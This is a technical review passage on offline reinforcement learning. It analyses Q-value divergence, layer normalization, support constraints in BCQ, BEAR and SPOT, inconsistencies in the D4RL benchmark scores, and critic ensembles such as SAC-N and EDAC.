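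The theory assumes that the policy's actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in their runs after some training, but they don't know why it happens. The theory also leaves out policy constraints and the slowly updated copy of the critic that most algorithms use to compute targets. In the single-pair loop, a delayed copy slows the growth but doesn't change the threshold. With many pairs, it may affect more than the speed of growth. In Yue and colleagues' tests on reduced locomotion logs, adding such a copy to DDPG raised its scores.

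### How fast the values grow

In the single-pair loop with a fixed κ, errors grow exponentially and form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Real networks behave differently because the kernel grows along with the weights, and the shape of the curve then depends on the optimizer.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, larger errors produce larger weight changes, which enlarge the kernel and speed up the next change. Yue and colleagues derive that the error of a two-layer network becomes infinite after a finite number of steps, and that the inverse of the error falls linearly to zero.

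They checked this on a toy task in which an agent moves on a plane and every reward is zero, so the true values are all zero. The log had 100 random state-action pairs. They fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500, and it predicted a crash at step 605, which is when the network's output became undefined. They used a toy task because the explosion on D4RL happens too quickly to record, so predictions of crash times are unlikely to be this precise in practice.

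Most offline RL code uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent size. Each weight then changes by about the learning rate per step, however large the errors are. During divergence, the weights grow linearly with the number of steps t, and the output of an L-layer network grows like t^L. On D4RL, Yue and colleagues found cubic growth with a three-layer critic, as the theory predicts.

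Cubic growth can look as if it is levelling off when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The upward divergence in the table of patterns is exactly cubic, with values 8, 27 and 64 times the first reading. On such a plot, the curve rises by 0.90, then 0.53, then 0.37 powers of ten. If both axes are logarithmic, the same readings form a straight line with slope 3. A researcher who sees a curve flattening at implausibly high values should replot it with both axes logarithmic before concluding that training has stabilized.

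### Normalization layers

If the loop comes from how the network extrapolates, changing the network should weaken the loop without any constraint on the policy. Yue and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread before the activation, so an extreme input can no longer produce extreme signals. They show for a two-layer network that the kernel between an ordinary input and a distant one stays bounded with normalization but grows in proportion to the distance without it. They describe their argument that this bound leads to a smaller eigenvalue as "an intuitive explanation rather than a rigorous proof".

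They compared several techniques on the Walker2d medium-expert log, using TD3 without the delayed copy:

- **Layer normalization** kept the eigenvalue low and the Q-values stable.
- **Weight normalization**, which rescales the weights instead of the signals, reduced both the eigenvalue and the divergence.
- **Batch normalization** began with a low eigenvalue, but it rose during training and the Q-values oscillated.
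- **Dropout and weight decay**, two standard remedies for overfitting, made little difference.

The failure of dropout and weight decay fits the earlier evidence that ordinary overfitting is not the main cause.

Yue and colleagues also tested layer normalization on Diffusion-QL, which combines a diffusion-model policy with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. In a large AntMaze task, a weak penalty gave decent scores at first, but the Q-values diverged and the score fell to zero. A penalty 20 times as strong kept the Q-values from diverging, but the policy copied the poor logged behaviour and never got out of the maze. Layer normalization with the weak penalty gave stable Q-values and good scores. Over six AntMaze tasks, layer normalization raised the average score at the end of training from 29.6 to 73.1.

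In the most demanding test, Yue and colleagues kept a random 10% or 1% of the records from nine D4RL locomotion logs. Full D4RL logs contain whole trajectories, so the state after one record is usually the starting state of another, where the critic also trains. Removing records at random breaks most of these links. At 1%, the values diverged in every algorithm they tried, including those with policy constraints or pessimistic critics. Layer normalization raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. It made little difference on the full logs.

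Those totals cover nine tasks, so even the improved CQL averaged about 33 per task. Layer normalization stopped the runaway growth in Q-values, but it couldn't make up for the missing evidence about which actions are good.

### Random actions that outrank logged ones

A mean Q-curve can look normal while the critic rates the wrong actions highest. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues therefore tracked a different quantity during training:

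Δ = average over logged pairs (s,a) of [ max Q(s,a') − Q(s,a) ],

where the maximum is over a set of actions a' drawn uniformly at random. If Δ is positive, the best-rated random action beats the logged one on average. The researchers computed Δ for BEAR and CQL on two D4RL Hopper logs:

| Log | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-expert | positive throughout and rising | generally negative |
| hopper-medium | positive, but relatively smaller | generally negative |

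The most striking result is on hopper-expert, where BEAR's critic came to assign some unlogged actions higher values than the expert's. The log comes from a nearly deterministic expert, so a random action should rarely be better than the logged one. BEAR's constraint keeps most unlogged actions out of the critic's targets, but it doesn't directly lower the critic's values for those actions, and the network extrapolates upwards there.

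Late in training on hopper-expert, BEAR's performance deteriorated, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues call "unlearning". CQL showed no such decline after the same number of steps. On hopper-medium, performance fluctuated without a sudden drop. A plausible explanation is that the actor must always trade off the constraint against the critic's Q-values, and its incentive to choose bad actions strengthens as Δ grows. But this is a single case on one log, and the experiment doesn't establish that the rise in Δ caused the decline.

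Performance does fall late in training in other cases. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues noted that BEAR sometimes gets worse in long runs, and suggested looking for a rule to decide when to stop training. Diffusion-QL's developers reported that the best scores during training averaged 75.4 across the six AntMaze tasks. When Yue and colleagues reran the code, the last ten checkpoints averaged 29.6, as noted above. Part of that difference comes from picking the best of many noisy checkpoints, but scores near zero on four of the tasks point to a real collapse. A rising Δ might serve as a stopping signal that needs no rollouts, but nobody has yet shown what level of Δ should end training.

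Comparing BEAR and CQL by Δ favours CQL. One standard version of CQL trains the critic to reduce a soft maximum of Q over all actions minus the Q of the logged action, which is nearly the same as Δ. A negative Δ for CQL therefore mainly confirms that its penalty worked.

The sign of Δ also depends on how many random actions the researcher draws. Suppose the critic assigns the logged action a value of 100, and its values for random actions are normally distributed with mean 90 and standard deviation 10. With 3 draws, the highest value averages 98.5, so Δ averages −1.5. For the same critic, Δ averages +5.4 with 10 draws and +15.1 with 100. Values of Δ are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of draws.

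Random actions are also only a proxy for unsupported ones. A Hopper action consists of three torques, each between −1 and 1. If the logged actions in a state stay within 0.1 of zero in every dimension, only one random action in 1,000 falls in that range. If they spread to within 0.5 of zero, one in eight does, and a set of ten random actions will contain at least one supported action about 74% of the time. A positive Δ may then be correct, since some actions may be better than those in a mediocre log.

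Random sampling can also miss the unsupported actions that matter, as it evidently did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A better version of the measure would discard random actions that pass the likelihood test and add the policy's own actions to the comparison.

### Flat curves with wrong values

In the single-pair loop, the curve goes flat as soon as Q(x) equals r + γQ(x*). This condition says nothing about whether Q(x*) is right. Suppose the logged action and the policy's action both earn 3 per step, in a task where the highest reward is 5. At γ = 0.99 the true value of both is 300. Let κ be 1, and let the critic rate the policy's unlogged action just 2 points above the logged one. The estimate for the logged action then settles where

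Q = 3 + 0.99 × (Q + 2),

which gives Q = 498. The curve is perfectly flat and just under the limit of 500, but the estimate is 66% too high. The eigenvalue measure would not detect this error either, because the matrix A doesn't contain the rewards.

A flat Q-value curve can hide divergence. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues mention that the training code can clip Q-values to a fixed range, so a diverging critic shows up as a flat line at the edge of that range. In that case, the distribution of Q-values is more informative than their mean. A flat curve can also be too low. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) warn that excessive pessimism can push down the values of logged actions as well as unlogged ones, so that the critic never approaches the best value the log supports.

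Stable Q-values don't guarantee high returns. When Kumar, Tucker and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Q-values on Hopper and Walker2d tended to diverge. After extensive tuning, they found a penalty strength that kept training stable, but the returns were still lower than with MMD.

Good returns also don't guarantee an accurate critic. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) tested how well the critics of four offline agents rank actions on nine D4RL locomotion logs. In each test state, they collected noisy actions from all four agents, ranked them with each critic, and compared these rankings with that of a near-optimal agent trained by interaction. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.16, and many of the best-performing agents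 had correlations close to zero.

The test is harsh because the reference critic estimates values for a near-optimal policy, while an offline critic estimates them for its own policy. The candidate actions may also have been so similar in value that even a good critic would rank them poorly. Still, correlations this low suggest that an agent can do well on D4RL even when its critic is poor at identifying the best of several plausible actions.

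## Do support constraints keep values accurate?

BEAR's developers designed it to keep the policy inside the support, but on Hopper's mixed log its critic overestimated returns by about 1,400, more than four times an expert's discounted return. The case for support constraints has three premises, and at least one of them must have failed there:

1. The constraint holds the policy's actions inside the support.
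2. The critic is accurate for actions inside the support.
3. The agent therefore earns what its critic predicts.

Returns alone can't show which premise failed. The third premise can fail even when the first two hold at every logged state, because supported actions can lead to states outside the log.

### How the constraints work

BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, draws N candidate actions from a conditional variational autoencoder fitted to the log, shifts each by at most Φ and takes the one with the highest Q-value. It has no explicit threshold for support, so N determines how rare an action it will consider. With N = 100, the setting Wu and colleagues used when they timed the method, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate comes from a group of actions with a total probability of 1% under β. For a group with a probability of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

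The shift matters most when the logged actions vary little. If logged torques have a standard deviation of 0.1, Φ = 0.05 moves a candidate by half a standard deviation. If they come from a nearly deterministic expert and have a standard deviation of 0.01, the same Φ can move a candidate by five standard deviations, far past the 1% cutoff of 2.58.

BEAR, from Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, trains its actor to maximize Q while keeping the average MMD between the actor's and the behaviour model's samples over the logged states at or below 0.05. A multiplier on the constraint rises when the MMD is above this threshold and falls when it is below. To compute the critic's targets, BEAR samples several actions from a delayed copy of the actor and uses the one with the highest estimate.

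A threshold of 0.05 is looser than it looks, because a wide kernel mainly compares average actions. For the Gaussian kernel with a variance of 20, MMD is approximately the difference between the averages divided by √20, so the policy's average action may be 0.22 from the log's. That is 2.2 standard deviations if the logged actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 22 if they have one of 0.01. Averaging over states loosens the constraint further. A policy that matches the log's average action in 90% of states could be 2.2 away in the other 10%, which is more than the full width of an action dimension. (These figures assume unlimited samples. The researchers also used Laplacian kernels, for which the numbers would differ.)

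Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT), the method of Wu and colleagues, puts the behaviour density directly into the actor's objective. It first fits an autoencoder to the log, then trains a TD3 actor to maximize

Q(s,a)/(average size of Q) + λ log β̂(a|s).

For example, suppose one action dimension has a logged mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first term rises with slope g as the action increases. The best action is then 0.01g/λ. At λ = 0.05, the weakest penalty Wu and colleagues tried on the locomotion tasks, a slope of 1 puts the action at 0.2, inside the 1% cutoff of 0.258, but a slope of 1.5 puts it at 0.3, outside the cutoff. The more steeply the critic's overestimation rises, the further the policy moves from the logged mean. At λ = 0.5 and a slope of 1, the action moves only to 0.02, although the cutoff is more than ten times as far from the mean. SPOT's penalty therefore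 pulls the policy towards common actions even well inside the support, rather than starting at a threshold.

Newer methods try to remove this pull. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty to zero inside the estimated support, so the policy can choose freely there. InAC, a 2023 method described in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), imitates logged actions but divides each one's weight by its probability under β. If β takes two equally good actions 90% and 10% of the time, the learned policy takes each half the time. However, an action with an estimated probability of 0.001 gets its weight multiplied by 1,000, so errors in the estimate matter a great deal for rare actions.

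### Do the chosen actions stay inside?

Unusually, Wu and colleagues measured this directly. On D4RL's medium and medium-replay logs, they trained SPOT, BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC and PLAS, whose policy chooses the hidden variable that a generative model decodes into an action. They trained each method with three or four settings of constraint strength. They then computed the log density of each trained policy's actions in the logged states, using 500 draws per action to tighten the autoencoder's bound. They took the 5th percentile of each policy's log densities as the strength of the constraint it actually met, and plotted return against that percentile.

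SPOT's penalty worked as intended, since the policy took only high-density actions when λ was large and was much more likely to take low-density ones when λ was small. BEAR met only a looser constraint than the other methods, and its returns were poor. This fits the arithmetic above, and Wu and colleagues conclude that MMD doesn't effectively prevent out-of-support actions. At any given 5th percentile, SPOT had roughly the best return of all the methods.

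The comparison favours SPOT, however, because the density model that scored the policies is the kind of model that SPOT's actor trained against. If the model wrongly gives an unlogged action a high density, SPOT's actor can learn to choose that action, and the test will count it as supported. A separate model fitted to other trajectories would make the comparison fairer. Wu and colleagues also left failed BEAR runs out of the plot after finding that new random seeds didn't fix the instability, although the policy's actions in those runs would have been the most worth examining.

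The 5th percentile doesn't show how low the density gets within the lowest 5% of actions, so a policy could take 40 actions far outside the support in a 1,000-step episode without changing the percentile. The experiment therefore shows that constraint strength controls the density of the policy's actions, but it doesn't show what fraction of them fall outside the support.

Wu and colleagues assume, without testing the critic, that policies meeting the same constraint carry the same risk of extrapolation error.

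### Are values accurate inside the support?

Support constraints provably keep values accurate in one special case. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a problem is deterministic with finitely many states and actions, and the critic stores each value separately, then a policy restricted to logged state-action pairs has no extrapolation error. Constrained Q-learning then does at least as well as the behavior policy β from every logged state. This guarantee doesn't cover problems with random transitions, where the finite log causes error, or neural critics, which don't store values separately.

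Kumar, Tucker and colleagues derive a bound that allows for errors in fitting the critic:

loss relative to the best policy ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × [C × δ + ((1−γ)/γ) × α].

Here δ is the critic's average fitting error under the worst allowed policy, C measures how much more often allowed policies can visit a state than the state appears in the log, and α is the most that a single backup can lose because the constraint excludes the best action. Loosening the constraint lowers α but raises C, so the bound captures the trade-off in choosing ε.

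The bound on the loss is far too weak to guarantee accurate values. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 9,900, so an average error of 0.01 contributes 99 even if C has its lowest possible value of 1. C can be much larger, because Kumar, Tucker and colleagues' bound on it for support constraints depends on the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach. If that state makes up 1% of the log, C can be about 9,900, and the bound on the loss is about 980,000 with the same average error. For comparison, an expert's discounted return on Hopper is about 320.

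The bound also needs δ to be small for every supported action, including rare ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argue that a flexible network should fit rare supported actions about as well as common ones. Fujimoto and colleagues' point about training mismatch suggests that it would fit them less well, since the loss gives rare pairs little weight. One way to compensate is to divide each record's loss by the estimated behaviour density, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues tried this on two tasks with medium-quality data and found little benefit. Perhaps BEAR's critic already fitted the rare actions well. They suggest instead that reweighting has little effect on neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, in which case the experiment doesn't show how well the critic fitted rare actions.

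Maximization bias also occurs among supported actions, and it gets worse as ε falls. Suppose the log has 1,000 records from very similar states, every action has the same true value, and individual returns have a standard deviation of 20. With ε = 10%, there can be up to ten supported actions with 100 records each. Each estimate then has a standard error of 2, and the highest of the ten is about 3 too high on average. With ε = 1%, there can be 100 supported actions with ten records each, and the highest estimate is about 16 too high on average.

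SPOT's own ablations give the clearest sign that a good constraint isn't enough. Wu and colleagues kept the density penalty but replaced TD3 with a soft actor-critic that outputs a distribution over actions, with and without the entropy bonus for the actor. The normalized scores on the larger AntMaze tasks fell sharply:

| AntMaze log | TD3 | Soft actor-critic | Soft actor-critic, no entropy bonus |
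|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 74.7 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| medium-diverse | 79.1 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| large-play | 35.3 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| large-diverse | 36.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |

The versions performed comparably on most locomotion tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse in the mazes to extrapolation error. They think the TD3 version is protected because TD3 adds small random noise to the actions in the critic's targets, which averages out narrow peaks of overestimation. But they also suggest that a stochastic policy is more likely to sample actions outside the support, which would be a failure of the constraint rather than of the critic's estimates within the support. They report neither densities nor prediction gaps for these runs, so the scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

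### MMD against KL

When Kumar, Tucker and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a limit on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, they expected the new constraint to be more restrictive.

The KL constraint performed well on data from a near-optimal policy, where matching β is a good strategy, and it learned faster than MMD on HalfCheetah's medium-quality log. It failed badly on the medium-quality logs for Hopper and Walker2d, where the Q-values tended to diverge. Adjusting the KL penalty automatically, as BEAR does for MMD, always gave an unstable solution. Even the stable, hand-tuned penalty produced lower returns than an MMD constraint with much less tuning.

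Excessive caution could explain the lower returns after tuning, but it doesn't explain the diverging values well, because a policy that copies β too closely should keep its actions where the critic has data. The divergence suggests that the KL constraint wasn't controlling the actions in the critic's targets.

One possible reason is that KL penalizes a policy for being narrow. Suppose β has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its KL from β is 1.81, the same as for a policy as wide as β whose mean has moved by 1.9 standard deviations. A tight KL limit therefore forces the policy to stay wide, and wide policies produce more extreme samples. If BEAR draws ten actions from a policy identical to β, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is beyond the 1% cutoff, and BEAR will use that action in the target if the critic overrates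 it. MMD with a wide kernel changes little when the policy narrows. Nobody has tested this explanation, and trouble with the automatic penalty could account for much of the divergence.

The good results for KL on near-optimal data may not generalize either. Behaviour-regularized actor-critic (BRAC) penalizes divergence from β. In the paper that introduced CQL, two versions of BRAC scored between −1.1 and 6.6 on D4RL's three expert locomotion logs, while BEAR scored between 106 and 110. This shows how much the result depends on the implementation, but it isn't a clean test of MMD against KL because the algorithms differ in more than their constraints.

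### Scores beside gaps

If support constraints kept values accurate and accurate values led to high returns, methods with small prediction gaps should score well. Hopper is the natural place to check, because CQL's developers measured gaps there for both BEAR and CQL. The table sets those gaps beside the normalized scores from the same paper, and adds the BEAR scores that Fu and colleagues report in the D4RL paper:

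| Hopper log | BEAR's gap | BEAR's score (CQL paper) | BEAR's score (D4RL paper) | CQL's gap | CQL's score (CQL paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 4.32 | 47.6 | 52.1 | −7.48 | 58.0 |
| mixed | 1,399.46 | 25.3 | 33.7 | −10.93 | 48.6 |
| medium-expert | 65.93 | 4.0 | 96.3 | −43.20 | 111.0 |

By the CQL paper's figures for both methods, CQL has negative gaps and higher scores than BEAR on all three logs. Oddly, though, BEAR's worst score, 4.0, is on a log with a moderate gap, while its score on the log with the enormous gap is middling.

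The D4RL paper's score of 96.3 for BEAR on Hopper implies a much smaller relative overestimate than a score of 4.0. A score of 4.0, which is a failure, corresponds to a return of about 110 per episode. If no reward is negative, the discounted return is at most 110, so a gap of 66 means that the critic overestimated by at least 60%. A score of 96.3, which nearly matches the expert, corresponds to about 3,110 per episode, or roughly 311 after discounting if rewards arrive at a steady rate. The same gap is then an overestimate of about 21%.

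According to the CQL paper, its baseline scores are based on those in the D4RL paper. They must come from an earlier version than the one with 96.3, because that version already includes results for CQL. The gaps presumably come from runs done for the CQL paper. It is unclear whether the BEAR agents with these gaps are the ones with these scores, so the table can't show how BEAR's overestimation affected its returns.

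No single set of runs tests all three premises. Wu and colleagues measured support and returns but not the critic's accuracy. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues compared Q-values with realized returns for BEAR and BCQ on Ant and Walker2d, but inferred from performance that the actions were supported. "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also reports gaps between estimated values and returns, but doesn't measure whether the log supports the actions. For BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues inferred the constraint's effect from returns and value estimates at different settings of Φ. BEAR's overestimate of 1,400 on the mixed log could therefore come from actions outside the support, errors inside it, or both.

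### Narrow and mixed logs

Averaging over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d gives a better view of how the constraints respond to different kinds of data. These averages use Fu and colleagues' scores, which come from three training runs per log:

| Log | Cloning | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4.5 | 5.9 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| medium | 23.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| medium-replay | 20.5 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 40.5 |
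| medium-expert | 51.4 | 77.7 | 63.3 | 90.7 |

BCQ barely improves on behavior cloning when trained on random data. On the random HalfCheetah data, it scores 2.2, compared with 25.1 for BEAR. This supports Kumar, Tucker and colleagues' criticism that BCQ stays too close to β. But their broader claim that BEAR does better on poor data has only weak support here, because the two methods score within 2 points of each other on the medium and medium-replay logs. BCQ is clearly ahead on medium-expert.

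BEAR's score drops most when expert data is mixed with random data. In the CQL paper, BEAR averages 108 on the three expert logs but 12 on logs that combine random and expert behaviour, while CQL falls only from 123 to 98. The combined logs still contain all the expert's actions, so a method that constrains only support should still perform well.

MMD with a single-peaked behaviour model could produce this failure. Suppose the expert always applies a torque of 0.8, random actions average 0, and each source supplies half the records. The average logged action is then 0.4. With the wide Gaussian kernel and the threshold of 0.05, the policy's average action can be at most about 0.62. The constraint therefore excludes the expert's action, even though it makes up half the log, and permits much rarer actions around 0.5. Wu and colleagues saw a milder effect of the same kind when they replaced SPOT's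 autoencoder with a Gaussian. The score on Hopper's medium-expert log fell from 99.3 to 79.9, but on the medium log, which comes from one policy, it rose from 86.0 to 96.6.

Hopper's medium-replay log mixes data from several policies, but it is also only a fifth the size of the medium log. Its small size may contribute as much as its mixture of policies to the low scores and BEAR's huge gap on it.

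Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, varied these properties more deliberately by changing the number of behaviour policies and how randomly they acted. Algorithms could lose a lot of performance when the behaviour became less random or the mixture changed. Standard measures of returns and exploration overlapped too much between the different kinds of log to tell them apart, so a researcher can't choose the right constraint strength from these statistics alone.

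A constraint that is too loose can make training fail. SPOT failed on Walker2d's medium log at λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a loose constraint. In the AntMaze tasks, they also let SPOT agents keep learning by interaction while gradually weakening the penalty to a fifth of its original strength. They did not weaken it further because bootstrapping errors were still serious, even though the agents could now test their actions. SPOT's total score over six tasks rose from 367.8 to 569.0, while implicit Q-learning's rose from 378.6 to 490.4. This suggests that a tight constraint had been limiting the agents, but that removing it entirely would have been dangerous.

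### How far to trust the D4RL comparisons

Some of the published scores are almost certainly copying errors. In the CQL paper's main table, all five baselines have identical scores on Walker2d's mixed and medium-expert logs (1.9, 11.3, 10.8, −0.3 and 0.9). The D4RL paper gives different medium-expert scores, including 40.1 for BEAR and 81.6 for the better version of BRAC. Using the D4RL paper's scores reduces CQL's lead over the best baseline on the medium-expert log from 87 points to 17.

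CQL's scores are also uncertain, because the published figures disagree about which belong to Hopper and which to Walker2d. On the medium-expert logs, the CQL paper reports 111.0 for Hopper and 98.7 for Walker2d, while the D4RL paper reports the reverse. On the medium logs, both papers report 58.0 for Hopper and 79.2 for Walker2d, but the raw returns in the D4RL paper convert to 79.2 for Hopper and 58.0 for Walker2d. The disagreement doesn't affect the averages in the table above, but it does affect the comparison of CQL's scores with its gaps on Hopper.

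The version of the logs can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Cloning scores 6.4 on Walker2d's medium-expert log in the D4RL paper and 107.5 on the later "v2" log in Wu and colleagues' table. On Hopper's medium-expert log, its score falls from 111.9 to 52.5. Different code may explain part of these differences, but scores from different papers are safe to compare only if the papers used the same version. Wu and colleagues warn that their AntMaze scores for BCQ and BEAR come from the old logs.

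On the v2 locomotion logs, SPOT totals 773.0 over nine tasks, ahead of CQL at 698.5, implicit Q-learning at 692.4 and TD3+BC at 677.4. The three baseline totals come from another paper's table. SPOT's scores are averages over ten runs, more than most papers use. The D4RL paper uses three runs per method. If the standard deviation between runs is 10, the difference between two methods then has a standard error of about 8 points, so BCQ's 2.4-point lead over BEAR on Hopper's medium log is too small to distinguish from chance.

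Tuning adds a bias that more runs don't remove. Wu and colleagues chose λ separately for each log by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a true offline agent could not do. If six settings were equally good, with the same spread between runs, the best of six three-run averages would be about 7 points too high. Wu and colleagues avoided this inflation by retraining with ten new seeds after choosing λ, but SPOT still benefited from a setting picked for each task. Fu and colleagues had proposed the stricter procedure of tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others. Their split assigns HalfCheetah and Walker2d to tuning and Hopper to evaluation, so tuning λ on Hopper violates it.

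Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the cost of tuning part of the comparison. They reimplemented a range of algorithms and tested ten of them on nine D4RL logs as follows:

1. Train 20 policies per algorithm, with settings drawn at random from a range that stays the same for every log.
2. Pick eight of the policies and try them out one episode at a time, with a rule that favours policies whose returns look high or are still uncertain.
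3. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
4. Repeat the selection 500 times and average the results.

No algorithm did well on every log. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC that penalizes distance from the logged actions, was best for at least one number of trial episodes on five of the nine logs, and implicit Q-learning on four. CQL, the clear winner in the earlier tables, did poorly. Jackson and colleagues left it out of the unified algorithm they built from the others because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity". More trial episodes sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On Hopper's medium log, some ReBRAC policies had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes, so they looked better after a single lucky trial.

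These results favor methods that keep the policy near the logged actions, as ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning do in different ways. They provide little evidence about support constraints in particular, because none of the ten algorithms was BCQ, BEAR or SPOT, and ReBRAC penalizes actions for their distance from the logged ones rather than for whether they fall within the data's support. Jackson and colleagues also compared only returns, so the test doesn't show whether the better algorithms had more accurate critics.

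A direct test of all three premises is now easier to run. Younis and colleagues host 31 logs in their D4RL collection and publish the script that generated each one, so other researchers can produce variants with a different behaviour policy. Because they choose the policy, they can compute its density exactly, without an autoencoder. If they recorded the density, predicted value and realized return of the same actions for BCQ, BEAR and SPOT, the results would show whether BEAR's 1,400 came from actions outside the support or from a critic that was wrong inside it.

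## Agents that leave the log without overestimating

BEAR overestimated its returns on Hopper despite its support constraint. The opposite case would be an agent with no constraint on its actions that often takes actions outside the log but still predicts its returns accurately. Agents with large ensembles of critics are the best candidates so far.

### The lowest of many critics

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took soft actor-critic and raised the number of critics from 2 to N. In this method, SAC-N, all the critics train towards the same target,

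r + γ[min Q̄ⱼ(s',a') − w log π(a'|s')],

where the minimum is over delayed copies of the N critics and w is the weight on randomness. The actor also maximizes the lowest estimate. The method doesn't model the behaviour policy or limit the actor's distance from the logged actions.

Taking the minimum penalizes disagreement. If the critics' estimates for an action are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them averages about

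m − cσ, where c ≈ Φ⁻¹[(N − 0.39)/(N + 0.21)]

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The multiplier c is about 0.6 for 2 critics, 1.9 for 20, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. Training pulls the critics together at logged actions but leaves them free to differ elsewhere, so unlogged actions get most of the penalty.

Suppose a state offers three actions. The critics agree closely about a logged action worth 105 (σ = 1) and an unlogged action worth 108 (σ = 1.5), and their average estimates are correct. A second unlogged action is worth only 100, but the critics put it at 125 on average and disagree widely (σ = 10). The lowest estimates are then roughly:

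| Critics | Logged, worth 105 | Unlogged, worth 108 | Unlogged, worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 107 | 119 |
| 20 | 103 | 105 | 106 |
| 100 | 102 | 104 | 100 |
| 500 | 102 | 103 | 95 |

With 2 or 20 critics, the policy picks the action with the inflated value. With 100 or more, it picks the best action, which is missing from the log.

An and colleagues checked part of this mechanism on HalfCheetah's medium log, using ten critics. They measured how far the lowest estimate fell below the average, both for actions from the behaviour policy and for uniformly random actions. This penalty was much larger for random actions throughout training, and the difference grew with N. As in earlier tests, though, random actions may not include those the learned policy chooses.

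### Critics per task

The number of critics varied enormously between robots. The table gives the settings that An and colleagues selected for SAC-N and for EDAC, a variant that needs fewer critics:

| Logs | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, all | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d, all except expert | 20 | 10 |
| Walker2d expert | 100 | 10 |
| Hopper medium-expert and replay logs | 200 | 50 |
| Hopper random, medium and expert | 500 | 50 |
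| Adroit hand tasks | 100 | 20 or 50 |

Some of these values of N are larger than necessary because the researchers tried to keep N similar across each robot's logs. On the replay logs, five critics or fewer were enough.

They attribute the need for so many critics to the critics' slopes near the logged actions. Suppose all the critics agree at a logged action, and each critic's estimate rises with a constant slope in some direction. At a distance k in that direction, any two estimates differ by k times the difference in their slopes. With slopes of 5, 10 and 15, neighboring estimates at k = 1 are 5 apart, so taking the minimum applies a penalty. If all three slopes are 10, the estimates rise equally and taking the minimum applies no penalty, even if the true value falls.

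An action has several dimensions, and the critics may disagree in most directions but agree in one. An and colleagues prove a bound on how much the critics' estimates vary in the direction where they agree most. For Hopper, whose actions are three torques, suppose the critics' slopes are scaled to length 1 and every pair of critics has slopes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Then in some direction the standard deviation of the estimates is at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and the policy can move that way with almost no penalty.

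EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) therefore adds a term to the critics' loss that penalizes similar slopes at logged actions. On Hopper's medium log, an agent with 50 critics scored 7.3 without this term and 102.2 with a weight of 0.5 on it. On the expert log, the score rose from 2.3 to 110.3. Too much diversity lowers the score when the logged behaviour is poor. On the random log, it fell from 25.3 without the term to 1.9 at a weight of 5.

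The penalty from critic disagreement is useful only if it is much larger for unlogged actions than for logged ones, so making the critics disagree about everything doesn't work either. An and colleagues tried rewarding disagreement at logged actions on Walker2d's expert log. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the critics' Q-values was 10.6 for the behaviour policy's actions and 15.1 for random ones. The average Q-value fell to −929 and the return to 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236.

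Large ensembles also require many parameters. Yu and colleagues counted 135.8 million for SAC-N with 500 critics, 13.7 million for EDAC and 1.5 million for their own method, which replaces most of the ensemble with random samples from each critic's last layer. All three methods scored between 100 and 102 on Hopper's medium log. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites as a drawback that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble.

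### Why 20 critics were not enough for Kumar and colleagues

An and colleagues' success is compatible with the CQL paper's finding that even the lowest of 20 critics overestimated returns by thousands. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues ran that test on Hopper, the robot that needs the largest ensembles. On Hopper's medium log, An and colleagues' agent failed even with 50 critics when nothing kept their slopes apart. On the medium-expert log, agents with 50 such critics scored 46.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 33 between runs. Both papers' results therefore suggest that 20 ordinary critics are too few on these logs.

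Increasing the number of critics from 20 to 500 turns failure into success, even though it raises the multiplier c only from 1.9 to 3.0. In the three-action example, a small increase in the penalty is enough to change which action the policy picks. Once the policy stops picking the action with the inflated value, that value no longer enters the critics' targets, which also stops the feedback loop that causes divergence.

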